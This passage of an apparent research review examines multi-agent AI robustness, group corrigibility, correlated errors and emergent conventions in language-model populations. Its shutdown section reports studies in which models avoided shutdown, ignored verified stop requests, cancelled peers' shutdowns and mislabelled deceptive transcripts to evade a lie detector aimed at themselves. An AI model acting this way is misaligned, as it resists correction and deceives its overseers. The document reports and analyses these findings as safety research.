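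Agents with different principals may not share a payoff. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose agents detect a threat to undersea cables. If both agents wait, each country gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one agent waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. It is an equilibrium for both to wait, but also for both to act, so the group is not corrigible, even though each agent would wait if the other were off. Each agent would also wait if it were assured that the other will. That assurance would not be enough in the advertising example, where agent 1 prefers to launch even when it knows that agent 2 is waiting.

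The premise that agents compare expected payoffs seems the least likely to hold for language models. A language model does not explicitly calculate μ or σ, although it may behave as if it did. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model skips approval more often when it expects another agent to act.

### Two earlier models

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each take one of two actions or let a human choose. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing, and the human chooses well with probability p. The pair is corrigible only if the sole equilibrium is for both agents to let the human choose.

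When each agent has a best action whatever the other does, a more rational human makes the agents more willing to ask the human. But when the agents may be in conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends on the opponent's, a more rational human can make an agent less willing to ask, depending on its beliefs. Both agents still ask within a certain range of beliefs, and Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest designing systems to stay within it.

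They also model an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the human always chooses well, some uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the defender ask. If the human chooses at random, the defender never strictly prefers asking. These results are more hopeful than those of Agrawal and colleagues, but both agents in the two-agent model hold the same beliefs, whereas those in the advertising example disagree about which campaign will lose money.

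Agents that learn from rewards can also learn behavior that discourages people from interrupting other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Bob's car behind Adam's. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does so when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam becomes afraid to brake even though his own car still obeys him. Methods that prevent a single car from learning to avoid interruptions do not solve this, because Bob's car is learning from the interruptions of Adam's. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose removing interrupted steps from the experience the agents learn from, which requires the agents to detect interruptions.

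### What language models do when told to stop

Shutdown tests on language models have mostly examined one agent at a time. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad does not consider this strong evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The study used a single harmless task, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and in a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

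*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses more realistic work. It inserted stop requests into recordings of coding tasks and of real developers' sessions, then had seven models continue from there. The models could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check the request's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set, at 11.7 per cent. On the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after a signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

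Small failure rates add up in a group even if its members do not influence one another. If each of ten agents independently ignores a stop request with probability 3.6 per cent, all ten stop only 69 per cent of the time. With a hundred agents, the figure is below 3 per cent. Copies of one model in similar situations are likely to fail together, so all the agents would stop more often than this, but it would also be more common for many to carry on together.

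Groups also make it harder to tell whether a stop request is genuine. Without the signature check, the failure rate on the second set of coding tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from 0 to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues then placed unauthorised stop requests in files and search results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. In a group, a stop request may arrive through another agent's message or a shared file. Any peer can stop an agent that obeys such requests, but an agent that ignores them may miss a genuine one passed on by its orchestrator.

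A notice on a shared machine could reach every agent that connects to it, whoever the agent's principal is. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested single agents by asking them to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling agents to stay out. Claude Code agents declined even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the task.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how agents respond to the shutdown of a peer. It put 15 models through 142 simulated situations in which a person lets an agent make a decision that affects the agent itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The agents resisted in 26.4 per cent of runs, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some situations, the agent had to shut down a related agent, such as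 its own sub-agent or another copy of the same model. When it resisted, it intervened directly in 70 per cent of runs, for example by cancelling the shutdown. That figure excludes runs in which the agent did not resist, so it is not the overall rate at which agents protected their peers.

Agents did not always protect a peer as much as themselves. When they labelled transcripts to train a lie detector, they passed off deceptive transcripts as honest in 21 per cent of runs if the detector would monitor the agents themselves, but in 7 per cent if it would monitor a peer or a human employee. Zhang and colleagues also cite Potter and colleagues' *Peer-preservation in frontier models* (2026), in which agents protected peers they were supposed to shut down.

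Whether resistance succeeded also depended on how the shutdown worked. Agents that resisted prevented the unwanted step in 82 per cent of cases when they had to carry it out themselves, but in fewer than half when it was already scheduled and would happen unless they interfered. An operator would therefore do better with a stop that does not need the agents' cooperation, though someone would still have to watch for interference.

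Each *SurvAIval* run tested only one agent, while another model simulated the person and the results of the agent's actions. A group test would send a stop order to several live agents working together and count how many stopped. It would also need to give each agent the order alone, at the same point in its task, to separate the effect of the group from how each agent behaves by itself. Without this comparison, the claim that individually corrigible agents can fail as a group is an untested prediction for language models.

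## What it means for a population to be robust

A population that keeps working after one of its agents shuts down is robust in that respect but may be fragile in others. Robustness relates a property to a disturbance, so a claim about it has to specify both. Suppose the agent that matches claims to storms in the Allianz pipeline crashes and has no replacement. Claims stop moving, so the pipeline loses its speed, but it keeps the safeguard that a person decides on every payment.

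A system can withstand one disturbance and be fragile to another. *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* describes gene networks that pass their signals through a small core. The core has several paths between its members, which helps the network keep working under disturbance, but anything that disrupts or hijacks the core can disrupt the whole network. A team of agents has a similar weak point if it can replace any worker but not its orchestrator.

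### Resistance, recovery and fault tolerance

A population resists a disturbance if its state does not change. It recovers if its state changes and then returns. It is fault-tolerant if it completes its task even though some members fail. If two of ten agents crash and the other eight take over their work, the population's state has changed permanently, but it can still be fault-tolerant. *The bottom–up approach to defining life* makes a similar distinction in biology between robustness, which preserves what a system does, and homeostasis, which preserves the state it is in.

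A naming-game experiment by Saab and Abdallah shows the difference between resisting a disturbance and recovering from it. After groups of identical agents had agreed on a label, they placed a record of a conflicting label in the agents' memory. When that record was the newest in memory, agreement broke down in all 18 runs with Qwen2.5-14B and all 18 with Qwen2.5-32B. When it was the oldest, agreement broke down in ten of the 14B runs, while the 32B groups resisted it in every run. Every group that lost agreement later recovered it and kept it to the end of the run.

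A claim that a population recovers should also include a time limit. If a group of trading agents takes an hour to return to sensible prices, that may be fast enough for a weekly order but far too slow for a stock exchange.

### How many faulty members a group can survive

The classical result on fault tolerance assumes faulty members can do anything, including telling different peers different things. Computer scientists call these Byzantine faults after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement despite f such faults.

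A population of three cannot tolerate one dishonest member. Suppose a coordinator sends two workers an order to buy or sell. Honest workers must all follow the same order, and if the coordinator is honest, they must follow the order it sent. Worker 1 receives "buy", but worker 2 says it received "sell". Either worker 2 is lying or the coordinator sent two different orders, and worker 1 cannot tell which. Worker 1 has to buy, because the coordinator may be honest. By the same reasoning, worker 2 has to sell if the coordinator told it to sell. A dishonest coordinator can therefore make two honest workers do opposite things.

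Adding a third worker solves the problem. Each worker tells the others what it received and then follows the majority of the three reports. If the coordinator is honest, each honest worker has two truthful reports and at most one false one, so the majority is correct. If the coordinator is the traitor, all the workers are honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

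The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three agents. If nine agents could tolerate three traitors, three agents could tolerate one by each simulating three of the nine, but three agents cannot tolerate a traitor. Ten agents can tolerate three traitors, but the basic procedure then takes more than 3,000 messages to pass on a single order. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because worker 2 can no longer invent an order from the coordinator.

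The procedure guarantees that all honest workers use the same sales figure, even if the coordinator passes on a false one, but it does not guarantee that the figure is correct. Lamport and colleagues recommend getting important inputs from several sources and taking a majority vote, but the vote assumes that healthy computers given the same input produce the same output. Two healthy language-model agents may answer differently, so an agent that gives an unusual answer is not necessarily faulty.

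The guarantee also assumes that honest members follow the procedure exactly, which language-model agents may fail to do when they negotiate in text. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on any one of the numbers their members had started with, when no agent preferred one number to another. Even with no faulty members, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4 per cent with Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell as groups grew. Groups with malicious agents mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. Using ordinary software to run the voting procedure would avoid many of these failures.

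According to *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), language-model agents are more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional software agents. Its voting scheme, which gives more weight to confident agents, worked well even when 85.7 per cent of the members were faulty. The scheme can exceed the classical limit of one-third because it uses information about confidence that the classical proof does not assume. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that relying on such signals is risky because a malicious agent can report false confidence.

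### When the members are copies

The bound takes the number of faults as given, so a designer who builds a group of ten agents to survive three faults assumes that four will not occur at once. If each agent fails independently in 1 per cent of runs, four or more fail together in about two runs in a million. If all ten are copies that fail on the same inputs, they all fail together in 1 per cent of runs, which is about 5,000 times as often. The theorem still holds, but the designer can no longer safely assume that at most three agents will fail at once.

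Shared errors also weaken a simple majority vote. Suppose each voter picks the wrong option out of two 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability that the majority is wrong if the voters err independently, if they all share a single judgement half the time and err independently otherwise, and if they always share it.

| Voters | Independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
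| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 10.0% | 20% |

When half of each voter's errors are shared with the others, eleven voters are only about as accurate as three independent ones. Adding another ninety barely helps, because no number of voters can bring the error rate below 10 per cent.

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 suggest that copies of a model can behave very similarly. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, although they could have chosen almost any name. In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half of them chose one of two projects: a program that draws images by tracing rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

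Agents that behave alike can also cause trouble when none of them malfunctions. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests may help one agent get its job through, but they overwhelm the system if every agent sends them. Auditing each agent individually could find no faults.

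Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and will not all be Claude models. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to act more alike than people would. The experiments do not measure how often copies share an error, so we cannot tell from them where a real group would fall in the table.

Many agents can fail together in actual use, as they did in the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). The agents may have failed together because they were similar, because they influenced one another, or both.

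### Mixing models

When copies of a model fail together, using different models helps only if those models make different mistakes, and often they do not. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but a vote misses the right answer when more models agree on a wrong one.

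Kohli measured how much independent information a mixed panel contains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for its best member and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel of independent judges with similar error rates. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

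An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models competition mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from their pairwise correlations. No vote among these models could therefore exceed 94.8 per cent accuracy on the test. The 5.2 per cent figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 of 330 problems.

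Using models from several developers makes their errors somewhat more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But it also found that more accurate models share more errors, so a designer who picks the best model from each developer may gain little independence.

Choosing models for their differences can make a group's vote more accurate. Tieman and Markou compared how 38 models structured their answers to open-ended prompts, using the fact that similar texts compress better together than dissimilar ones. They then had groups of five dissimilar models vote on separate test questions. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose members were equally accurate. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer errors. The models did not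 interact, so the result may not apply to agents that read one another's messages.

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had groups of three agents choose between two options with no right answer, see one another's choices and choose again. The scale for the final result ran from −1 (unanimous for one option) to +1 (unanimous for the other). For groups of identical models, the average result ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on the model and on how strongly Okawa pushed it towards one option. For groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, the average ranged from −0.5 to 0.2.

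Okawa attributes the narrower range to the models' different response curves. If one model switches sides when half its peers do and another switches only when nearly all do, a small majority moves only part of the group. Models that lean in opposite directions also offset one another, which would not happen if they all leaned the same way. Okawa then tried using copies of one model with slightly different temperatures, the setting that controls how random their output is. In simulated investment decisions and evaluations of AI answers, this reduced bias and improved performance.

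Variety among agents can prevent a useful consensus as well as an unwanted one. In Saab and Abdallah's game, ten Qwen2.5 agents of three sizes reached lasting agreement in all three runs with random pairing. When two of them were replaced with agents running Yi, a model from another developer, the group still reached agreement at some point in every run but never held it through the last 20 rounds. Groups made up only of Yi agents ended in agreement in 17 of 18 runs, so Yi agents are not poor coordinators in general. In another mixed group, Yi agents adopted a label from a different model in at most 3 per cent of the encounters where they could have, and the other models adopted Yi's label in at most 5.7 per cent. Some pairing rules repeatedly left that group split eight to two.

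Three runs per mix are too few for precise estimates, but they show why a designer should test the mixture itself. The benefit of mixing agents also depends on the task, because disagreement can expose an error when agents check one another's work but only hinders them when they all need to use the same file format.

### A robust wrong answer

A group can be robust in an undesirable way, by settling on a wrong answer. Saab and Abdallah gave groups of six identical agents 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. With random pairing, all six agents ended on the same wrong answer in 27.8 per cent of runs and on the right answer in 13.8 per cent. When the software paired agents with similar preferences, unanimous wrong answers fell to 18 per cent and unanimous right answers to 8 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about a third. An operator who monitored only agreement would have preferred random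 pairing, although it barely improved the answers.

If a group follows its majority into a wrong answer and then ignores every objection, only its agreement is robust, because it had no correct answer to preserve. It is more useful to test whether the group ends with the right answer whichever answer it starts from. Such a group has to resist bad arguments when it is right and accept good ones when it is wrong, so making it resist all arguments does not help.

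### Resisting intruders and operators

The same conflict arises between robustness and control. Suppose a group of ten agents can ignore any three members that try to change its plan. The group will also ignore a correction that an operator sends through three members, unless the others can recognise that it came from the operator. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* observes that an agent cannot tell trustworthy messages from faulty ones using only what it receives from its neighbours.

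Making agents more suspicious can also interfere with ordinary cooperation. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, Qwen3-14B groups with no malicious members reached valid agreement in 75.4 per cent of runs when told that everyone was cooperative, but in 59.1 per cent when warned that some members might be malicious. Agreement also took about twice as long with the warning. Anthropic found that some agents believed a source that repeatedly lied. More scepticism would reduce that problem, but it would worsen another that Anthropic found, in which some groups ignored a member who held the decisive fact.

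The definition of robustness requires the designer to say whose interference the group should withstand. A group can be robust to instructions from strangers and still accept its operator's, if the agents can distinguish the two. Signed instructions make that possible, but they do not ensure obedience. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, some agents kept working after verifying the request. But if the operator can stop the software that runs the agents, the agents can become harder to persuade without becoming harder to stop.

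## Shared conventions and biases that no single agent has

A convention is an arbitrary choice that each member of a group makes because the others make it, such as a date format or the name of a shared folder. A group of agents can settle on a convention that nobody chose for it, which the group's operator must then accept or work to change. Researchers use the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995, to study how this happens. The label games described earlier are variants of it.

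### How the game works

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a version of a word-matching game with language models. Software picks two agents at random from the population, and each chooses a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent then learns its partner's word, and the software picks another random pair.

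Agents start with empty memories and usually remember their last five encounters, including both words and the points. They never see what the whole population is doing, and they are rewarded only for agreement within their own pair. The prompt does not mention a population. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models about the prompt, and every answer described a game against a single opponent.

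The classical naming game uses simple programs that follow fixed rules. One agent says a word from its list. If the listener's list already has the word, both agents delete all their other words; otherwise, the listener adds it. Populations of these programs and of language models both reach agreement, but each word is equally likely to win among the simple programs, while some words win far more often than others among language models.

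### How an early accident spreads

Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 agents chose each of two letters, Q and M, after different short histories. With an empty memory, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. An agent almost always repeated its letter after matching its partner, and almost always switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch.

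Suppose a population has four such agents. Agents 1 and 2 meet first, and agent 1 chooses Q while agent 2 chooses M. Each now leans towards the other's letter, so agent 1 will choose M with probability 0.95 and agent 2 will choose Q with probability 0.995. Then agents 3 and 4 meet and both happen to choose M. The chance of this was about one in four, and two Qs were almost as likely. But now that both have chosen M, each will repeat it with probability 0.99.

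Next, agent 1 meets agent 3. Both choose M, as expected, and are now almost certain to choose it again. When agent 2 meets agent 4, agent 2 chooses Q and agent 4 chooses M. Agent 2 has now failed with both letters and will choose M next with probability 0.85, while agent 4 will probably switch to Q. Every agent has played twice, and on average three of the four will choose M next. One lucky match has given M a majority, which makes further matches on M more likely.

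If agents 3 and 4 had both chosen Q instead, the mirror-image encounters would have helped Q less. The table compares the two cases.

| The agent's first two encounters | Chance of M next, after a lucky match on M | Chance of Q next, after a lucky match on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Failed, then matched | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Failed twice | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Matched, then failed | 0.159 | 0.064 |
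| Expected number of agents out of four | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Agents with empty memories have no clear preference between the letters, but agents with mixed experience do. M therefore gains more from lucky matches than Q does. The difference matters most early on, when many agents have seen both letters.

### Bias in groups of unbiased agents

Ashery and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly in groups of 24 agents with a list of ten letters. Groups of all four models reached agreement, and all except the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds. A round has as many encounters as there are agents, so each agent plays about twice. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents took about as many rounds to agree as smaller groups.

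When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents strongly preferred A from the start, and their groups consistently settled on it. When the list had only ten letters and excluded A, Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference in their first choice, but their groups still settled on some letters much more often than others.

None of the four models had a significant first preference when the list contained only Q and M. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), reports 40 runs per model. M won all 40 with Llama 3 and with Llama 3.1, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude. The result for Claude is weak evidence of a bias, since 40 fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

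Agents with no significant preference may still have a small one. The slight lean of Llama 3.1 agents towards M could be real, and in the classical game even a small preference can decide the outcome, so some of their collective bias may come from an individual bias too small to detect. But their different responses to Q and M after mixed experience cannot come from their first choices. A hidden preference for M is also unlikely to explain the result for Llama 3, whose agents chose Q first in 51.3 per cent of 5,000 trials although all 40 groups settled on M.

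This effect does not seem to require training a model to follow instructions. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training had almost no preference between two random strings of characters in the first encounter, but favoured one of them by 63 to 37 per cent in the second, averaged over the possible histories. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models may recognise the game from their training data, though recognising the game would not by itself determine which string an agent prefers.

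### Overturning a convention

A few committed agents may be able to change a convention that a group has already agreed on. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added committed agents, which always chose the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole group to the other letter.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
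|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

With fewer committed agents, the group ended up in a mixed state. The critical share was about 25 per cent in experiments with people and between 10 and 40 per cent in theoretical models. The figures for Llama 3 are not directly comparable with the others because its agents remembered only three encounters and the experimenters ran three trials per condition instead of ten.

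The share of committed agents needed to replace a convention measures both controllability and robustness. In a population of 24 Claude agents, an operator or an attacker needs to control five. Those five only have to keep choosing the same letter, without arguing, lying or breaking into anything.

The effort also depends on the direction of the change. One committed agent could move 48 Llama 3 agents from Q to M, but moving them from M to Q took six. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, so an operator who wanted them to keep using Q would have to keep intervening. For every model except Llama 3, the test gave committed agents 30 rounds to succeed, and a smaller number might succeed with more time.

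### Amplified, created and reversed biases

Running a language model for every choice takes too much computation in large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, instead measured each model's choice probabilities in advance. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. For each memory, they read the probability of each word directly from the model's output. Simulated agents then drew their words at random according to these stored probabilities.

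An earlier version, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), reports two checks of this method. The first used Microsoft's Phi-4 with a memory of three encounters and compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 actual answers for each of 64 memories. Four comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce. In three test cases, simulated groups also showed nearly the same collective biases as groups of live models.

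Flint and colleagues applied the method to Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, using eleven word pairs with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". They defined individual bias as an agent's preference when its memory is empty, and collective bias as the share of runs in which the group settled on each word.

In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some of them. Llama and GPT agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" more often than the agents did alone.
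- It created a preference where agents had none. Llama and GPT agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- It reversed a preference. Llama and GPT agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups usually settled on "gay".

In the classical game, where individual bias is fixed, groups only amplify that bias. Groups of language models can also create or reverse a bias, because the agents' preferences change with the contents of their memory. The direction of the group's bias also depends on the model. Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her" while GPT and Llama groups favoured "his".

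Such a bias is partly present in the individual agents. Flint and colleagues predicted what groups would do from probabilities they had measured one agent at a time. The bias appears in an agent's responses to particular memories but not in its first choice, so an audit that only asks for a first preference would miss it. An individual audit could reveal the bias if it covered all the memories that arise in a group and someone then calculated their combined effect. A university article by Quadir on the study therefore goes too far in concluding that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it".

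### How group size makes the outcome certain

Small groups can settle on either word, but the larger the group, the more often it settles on the same one. When GPT agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000.

Flint and colleagues found this pattern for every model and word pair, but the group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", whereas Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000 agents. When Llama agents chose between "straight" and "gay", group size also changed the direction of the bias, which reversed towards "gay" only in groups of six or more. A test with five agents would have missed this reversal.

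Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why larger groups are more predictable, using a simpler game in which one agent names an object and another listens. The listener moves a fraction α of the way towards the label it hears. Speakers have a slight bias h towards one label. In a group of N agents, that label wins with a probability of approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

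Suppose α is 0.2 and h is 0.02, which raises a speaker's chance of using the label from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The label then wins 69 per cent of the time with 8 agents, 92 per cent with 24 and more than 99.99 per cent with 100.

Up to constant factors, the formula follows from comparing the effects of chance and bias. One message moves the group's average by about α/N in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so chance alone takes about (N/α)² messages to bring the group to agreement. The bias moves the average by about αh/N per message, always in the same direction, which adds up to about Nh/α over (N/α)² messages. This total grows with N, so the bias determines the outcome in a large group, while a small group reaches agreement by chance before the bias has had much effect.

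Tanaka also ran the game with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of eight varied from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". The formula assumes that the bias does not change with experience, so it can explain amplification but not the reversals that Flint and colleagues found.

In opinion experiments with 20 to 500 agents, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) similarly found that the pull of the majority stayed steady or grew with group size. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) counts a shared habit as a norm only if the group could have settled on something else. By that definition, agreement on the same word can be a norm in a small group but not in a large one, where the outcome is more certain.

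### Basins of attraction

To explain the reversals, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, which describes an infinitely large population by the share of agents with each possible memory. If x_k is the share with memory k, it changes according to

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that lose memory k when a new encounter updates it. The sum counts agents that gain it, where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The dynamics of the whole population are not random, so the starting point determines the result.

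A fixed point is a state in which all these shares stay constant. It is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. The two most important candidates for stable fixed points are the states in which all agents remember only the same word. The basin of attraction of a stable fixed point is the set of starting states from which the population ends up there.

Basins can reverse a preference, and group size affects how often they do. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a group ends on word A if at least 40 per cent of its first choices are A, and otherwise ends on B. Each agent chooses A first with probability 0.45, so the agents individually prefer B. At least 40 per cent choose A in 73 per cent of cases for a group of ten, and in 99.9 per cent of cases for a group of 1,000. The group usually settles on A despite its members' initial preference because 45 per cent is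 inside A's basin. Small groups reach B more often only because the share of their first choices that are A varies more.

A population can keep using the losing word only if agreement on that word is a stable fixed point. The 2025 version reports that for "White" and "African", agreement on either word is stable in GPT populations. Large groups that start with empty memories always choose "African", but a group that already agreed on "White" could keep using it. In Llama populations, agreement on "White" is unstable, so even a small disturbance would grow.

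Some populations never agree. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" stayed mixed because agreement on either word was unstable. Smaller groups did agree on a word, so a deployer who tested only a small group could wrongly expect a large one to agree too.

### When agents meet only some of the others

Flint and colleagues assumed that any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same choice probabilities but placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

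The two exceptions were both GPT pairs. "Tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5 per cent of runs when all agents could meet, but "short" won at least 94.5 per cent when each agent had only four neighbours. The models, words and group sizes were the same, so the reversal came entirely from who could meet whom.

The network also affected how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues tested groups of 10,000 agents on a network with a few very well-connected agents, or hubs. The median share needed to overturn the convention was 3 per cent when the committed agents were the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections.

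When committed agents were placed at random, fewer were usually needed on networks than in fully mixed groups, where every agent can meet every other. Llama was an exception when the group started with the model's preferred word. Testing a population only when it is fully mixed may therefore make it look more robust than it is.

### What a sweep over group sizes can tell a deployer

A sweep repeats the same test with groups of different sizes. Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of both studies of fully mixed groups, recommends sweeps because "testing a single group size is not enough either" (quoted by Quadir). Quadir also reports that Flint and colleagues ran simulations with up to a million agents.

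Testing a range of group sizes can show a deployer whether the outcome depends on luck, whether the preferred option changes with size, and roughly at what size the outcome becomes certain. The range should include the planned size and any size the group might grow to. Otherwise, a company that tests a group of five agents and later adds a sixth could miss a change like the one in Llama's preference.

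The number of runs limits how certain the conclusion can be. If 50 runs all end the same way, the other outcome could still have a probability of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 1,000 runs all end the same way, that limit falls to 0.3 per cent. That many runs take far less compute with stored probabilities than with live models.

Stored probabilities are practical only for very simple agents. Even with only two words, extending the memory from five encounters to ten would increase the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. An agent that reads documents and writes free text has far too many possible memories to list. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Biases still appeared and grew with group size, but it is unclear whether the full range of effects, including reversal, also occurs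 in that version.

A sweep also cannot show that an outcome is harmful. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for a gap between what agents prefer individually and what their group chooses, not for a departure from human values. A group that reverses its members' preference could choose the option its deployer wanted. To judge the outcome, the deployer needs a separate standard, such as whether the group chose the correct file format or treated customers fairly.

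The thresholds do not carry over to other deployments. Flint and colleagues studied groups of identical models using words that referred to nothing outside the game. A different prompt, task or mix of models could change the agents' responses and therefore the threshold. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so a deployer would need to repeat the sweep with the current model.

Starting every run with empty memories shows which convention a new group will adopt, but not whether an established group could keep a different one. A deployer can test this by starting some groups with each possible convention already in memory and adding committed agents until the group changes convention. If agents meet only some of the others, the test also needs a realistic network, with committed agents at the hubs in some runs.

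## How following the majority can lock a population into a state

A group can keep a collective choice even if its members remember nothing, including their own earlier choices. Suppose 100 agents each support option A or option B. Software repeatedly picks one agent at random, shows it what all the others support and asks it to choose. If 95 agents support B, the next agent sees a nearly unanimous list and will probably choose B, so the list stays nearly unanimous for the agent after it.

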